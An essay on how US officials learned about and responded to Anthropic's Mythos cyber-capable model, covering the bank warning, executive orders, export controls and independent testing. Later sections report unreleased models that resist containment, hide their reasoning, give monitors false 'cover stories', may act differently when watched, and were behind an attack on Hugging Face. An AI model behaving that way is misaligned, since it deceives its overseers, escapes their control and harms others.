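In early April 2023, Biden sat in the Oval Office with several advisers while an aide typed requests into ChatGPT. Diamond reports in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that the aide asked for a summary of a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware as a Bruce Springsteen song, and that the demonstration wowed Biden. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, recalled that ChatGPT also explained the case as if to a first grader and wrote a formal legal brief. According to Quartz, Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, behind the president's desk.

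Other demonstrations were more unsettling. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in an interview published by Fortune (2023) that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. He also watched realistic fake videos of himself, known as deepfakes. In a recording included in Alabama Public Radio's *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (2024), he joked that his reaction was "when the hell did I say that?"

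Biden spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, according to an Associated Press report on News 12. The film probably had little influence on his executive order on AI. It premiered on 12 July, and according to Fortune (2023), the order was months in the making and Biden was already alarmed. *WarGames* had more effect on Ronald Reagan because he asked a general whether its plot was possible, and the general checked.

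Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, set standards for testing, and provided guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling guidance closely matches what Biden had seen, since a convincing fake of himself would have shown him that voters could be fooled. The requirement to share test results has no clear connection to a Springsteen song or a cloned voice, and more likely came from experts and officials. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners at several gatherings.

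The aides' accounts are also weak evidence of why Biden signed the order. Reed was speaking as the White House announced it, when he had good reason to describe the president as curious and engaged. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, said the administration was under pressure to act after ChatGPT came out, so Biden might have signed much the same order without seeing any demonstration.

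Donald Trump abolished Biden's safety review in January 2025, then introduced a similar but voluntary one in June 2026, as PPC Land points out. Mythos was one of the main reasons he changed course.

### Who learned about Mythos, and what they did

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. In June it added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries.

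Anthropic had briefed some officials before the announcement, but a briefing did not guarantee access. The table draws mainly on Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) and CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

| Officials | Access to Mythos Preview | What they did |
|---|---|---|
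| US Treasury | Negotiating for it in April | Warned the heads of large banks on 7 April |
| Federal Reserve | Still asking for it on 15 July | Warned the banks jointly with the Treasury |
| National Security Agency | Yes, by 19 April | Used it, for purposes that are not public |
| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Reportedly yes, by 21 April | Reportedly tested it |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Briefed, but no access on 21 April | No response reported |
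| White House staff | Not reported | Met Anthropic's head on 17 April and sped up work on AI policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Published its own tests |
| Bank of Canada | Not reported | Met major banks on 10 April |

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the bank chiefs to a meeting at short notice. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system rather than the government's existing dispute with Anthropic. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money. Bessent had spent his career in finance and could see what such an outage would mean. Nobody has reported that he had tried the model, and his knowledge of banking was probably more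 useful here than skill with a chatbot.

The agencies with the most obvious need for the model did not always get it. CISA helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, but it had lost more than a third of its staff and was not on Anthropic's list. The National Security Agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Federal Reserve had warned banks about Mythos, but its own staff could not use the model to look for security flaws in the Fed's systems. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate in July, "We are not the deciders as to who has access".

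Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was already in charge of work on AI and cybersecurity. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says that Mythos led the administration to speed up this work. A draft order would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable models before release. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

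The order Trump signed on 2 June asks companies for 30 days, and they can refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach, but notes that it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. FedScoop reports that on 3 June Bessent told Senator Mark Warner that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" and disputed that Trump had scaled it back. But Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Trump's reversal in May had angered Bessent and Wiles.

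Later in June the government briefly went much further. An export control directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5, an updated version of the model, and Fable 5, a version it had released more widely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and the government lifted all the controls by the end of the month.

Legislators mostly learned about Mythos from the news and from witnesses. Senators considering Warsh's nomination discussed it with him in April, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models*. In July, Senator Jack Reed's questions revealed that the Federal Reserve was still waiting for access, and he didn't need to have used the model to ask them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" in August, while the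 administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. In September, members of both parties pressed Bessent about AI at a House hearing, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

### Whether the alarm was proportionate

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was a large advance at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

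The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even if their tools are no better. Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that developers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

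This supports the April warning to the banks, though for a slightly different reason than officials may have had in mind. If older models could already find many of the flaws, attackers had part of what they needed before Mythos existed, and banks would have to repair known flaws faster whether or not Mythos was restricted. Even if the meeting had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $10 billion outage, it was worth $10 million, far more than a few hours of five executives' time. Officials acted on the day of the announcement, two months before Epoch AI's review, and their estimate of the risk was reasonable given what anyone could have known then.

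Their questions are much harder to judge because the meeting produced no written record. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, Ovais Rehman Shah argues that this left the banks unable to verify the grounds for the warning or to tell what regulators expected of them. He proposes a confidential written summary that each bank would pass to its board's risk committee. A useful question for the bank chiefs would have been how many days their banks take to repair a serious flaw after learning of it. A summary would have let regulators compare the answers with what happened later.

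The government did worst at avoiding false assurance. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Viewers could easily have concluded that the government controlled the release and was checking the model thoroughly. By other accounts, Anthropic made the decision itself after its own tests. CISA still had no access to the model eleven days later, and the Federal Reserve had none after three months.

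The export controls can't be judged in the same way. They hurt Anthropic's customers and lasted only a few weeks. The short duration might mean that officials overreacted or that the company fixed something. The directive cited "national security authorities", but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the evidence behind it.

### Models that the public cannot use

A leader who had used public chatbots every day until April 2026 would not have discovered what Mythos could do. The tools the Senate approves for its staff would not have helped either, since they are ordinary commercial products. When a public chatbot refuses to help break into a bank, a leader also can't tell whether it would have been able to. Even with full access to Mythos, a finance minister would have needed a security specialist to use it well.

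The gap between public and internal models seems to have grown since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

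The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the account in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Public evidence also shows what unreleased models can do. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, and others were responsible for the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

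Officials can still learn from using public models, because some unreleased abilities reach the public later. Fable 5, for example, came out about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a regulator who waits for the public version will be too late for decisions about whether to train a model and how the company may use it internally.

Demonstrations of internal models would only partly close the gap. Mills's sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Such a model might behave well in front of a visiting minister and differently when unobserved. Observers could not change how the bomb at Bikini behaved, although the members of Congress there watched from too far away to understand its effects.

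### Depending on the developer, and what independent testers can add

Officials who cannot try a model depend heavily on the company that made it. Anthropic knew the most about Mythos, but it also decided who could use it, and it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. In *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), a Trump adviser told Axios that the White House meeting was partly meant to work out which claims were nonsense. Another official complained, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government."

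That could be true even if Anthropic's warning was entirely accurate. A frightening briefing can win a company influence and advertise its product. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate it. Another company might play down a danger to avoid a delay. In both cases, an official who has only the company's account has little to compare it with.

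Independent testers can supply some of what is missing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the British government's testers found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI adds that Mythos completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. As Quinn notes, the Institute's tests also could not show whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. That limit mattered to finance officials because large banks are better defended than most organisations. The tests therefore confirmed that Anthropic's warning had substance, but did not show that Mythos could break into a bank.

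METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Its results can show a leader how fast AI is improving. But METR, like Britain's institute, needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

The American government's testers have had the same difficulty and some others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had voluntarily submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, three months after the administration picked him. A White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story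 from November. Informal reporting might get urgent results to decision-makers sooner. It also raises doubts about the centre's independence, since its staff could find it harder to report a serious danger to the office of a president who has called the idea of an AI catastrophe a hoax.

Even a good independent test can mislead a leader who doesn't know what the testers examined. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found they were partly right, because some of the published results came from an earlier version that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners was much stronger. An official reading a test report should ask which version the testers had, what the company did not let them try, and whether the company is already using a more capable model internally.
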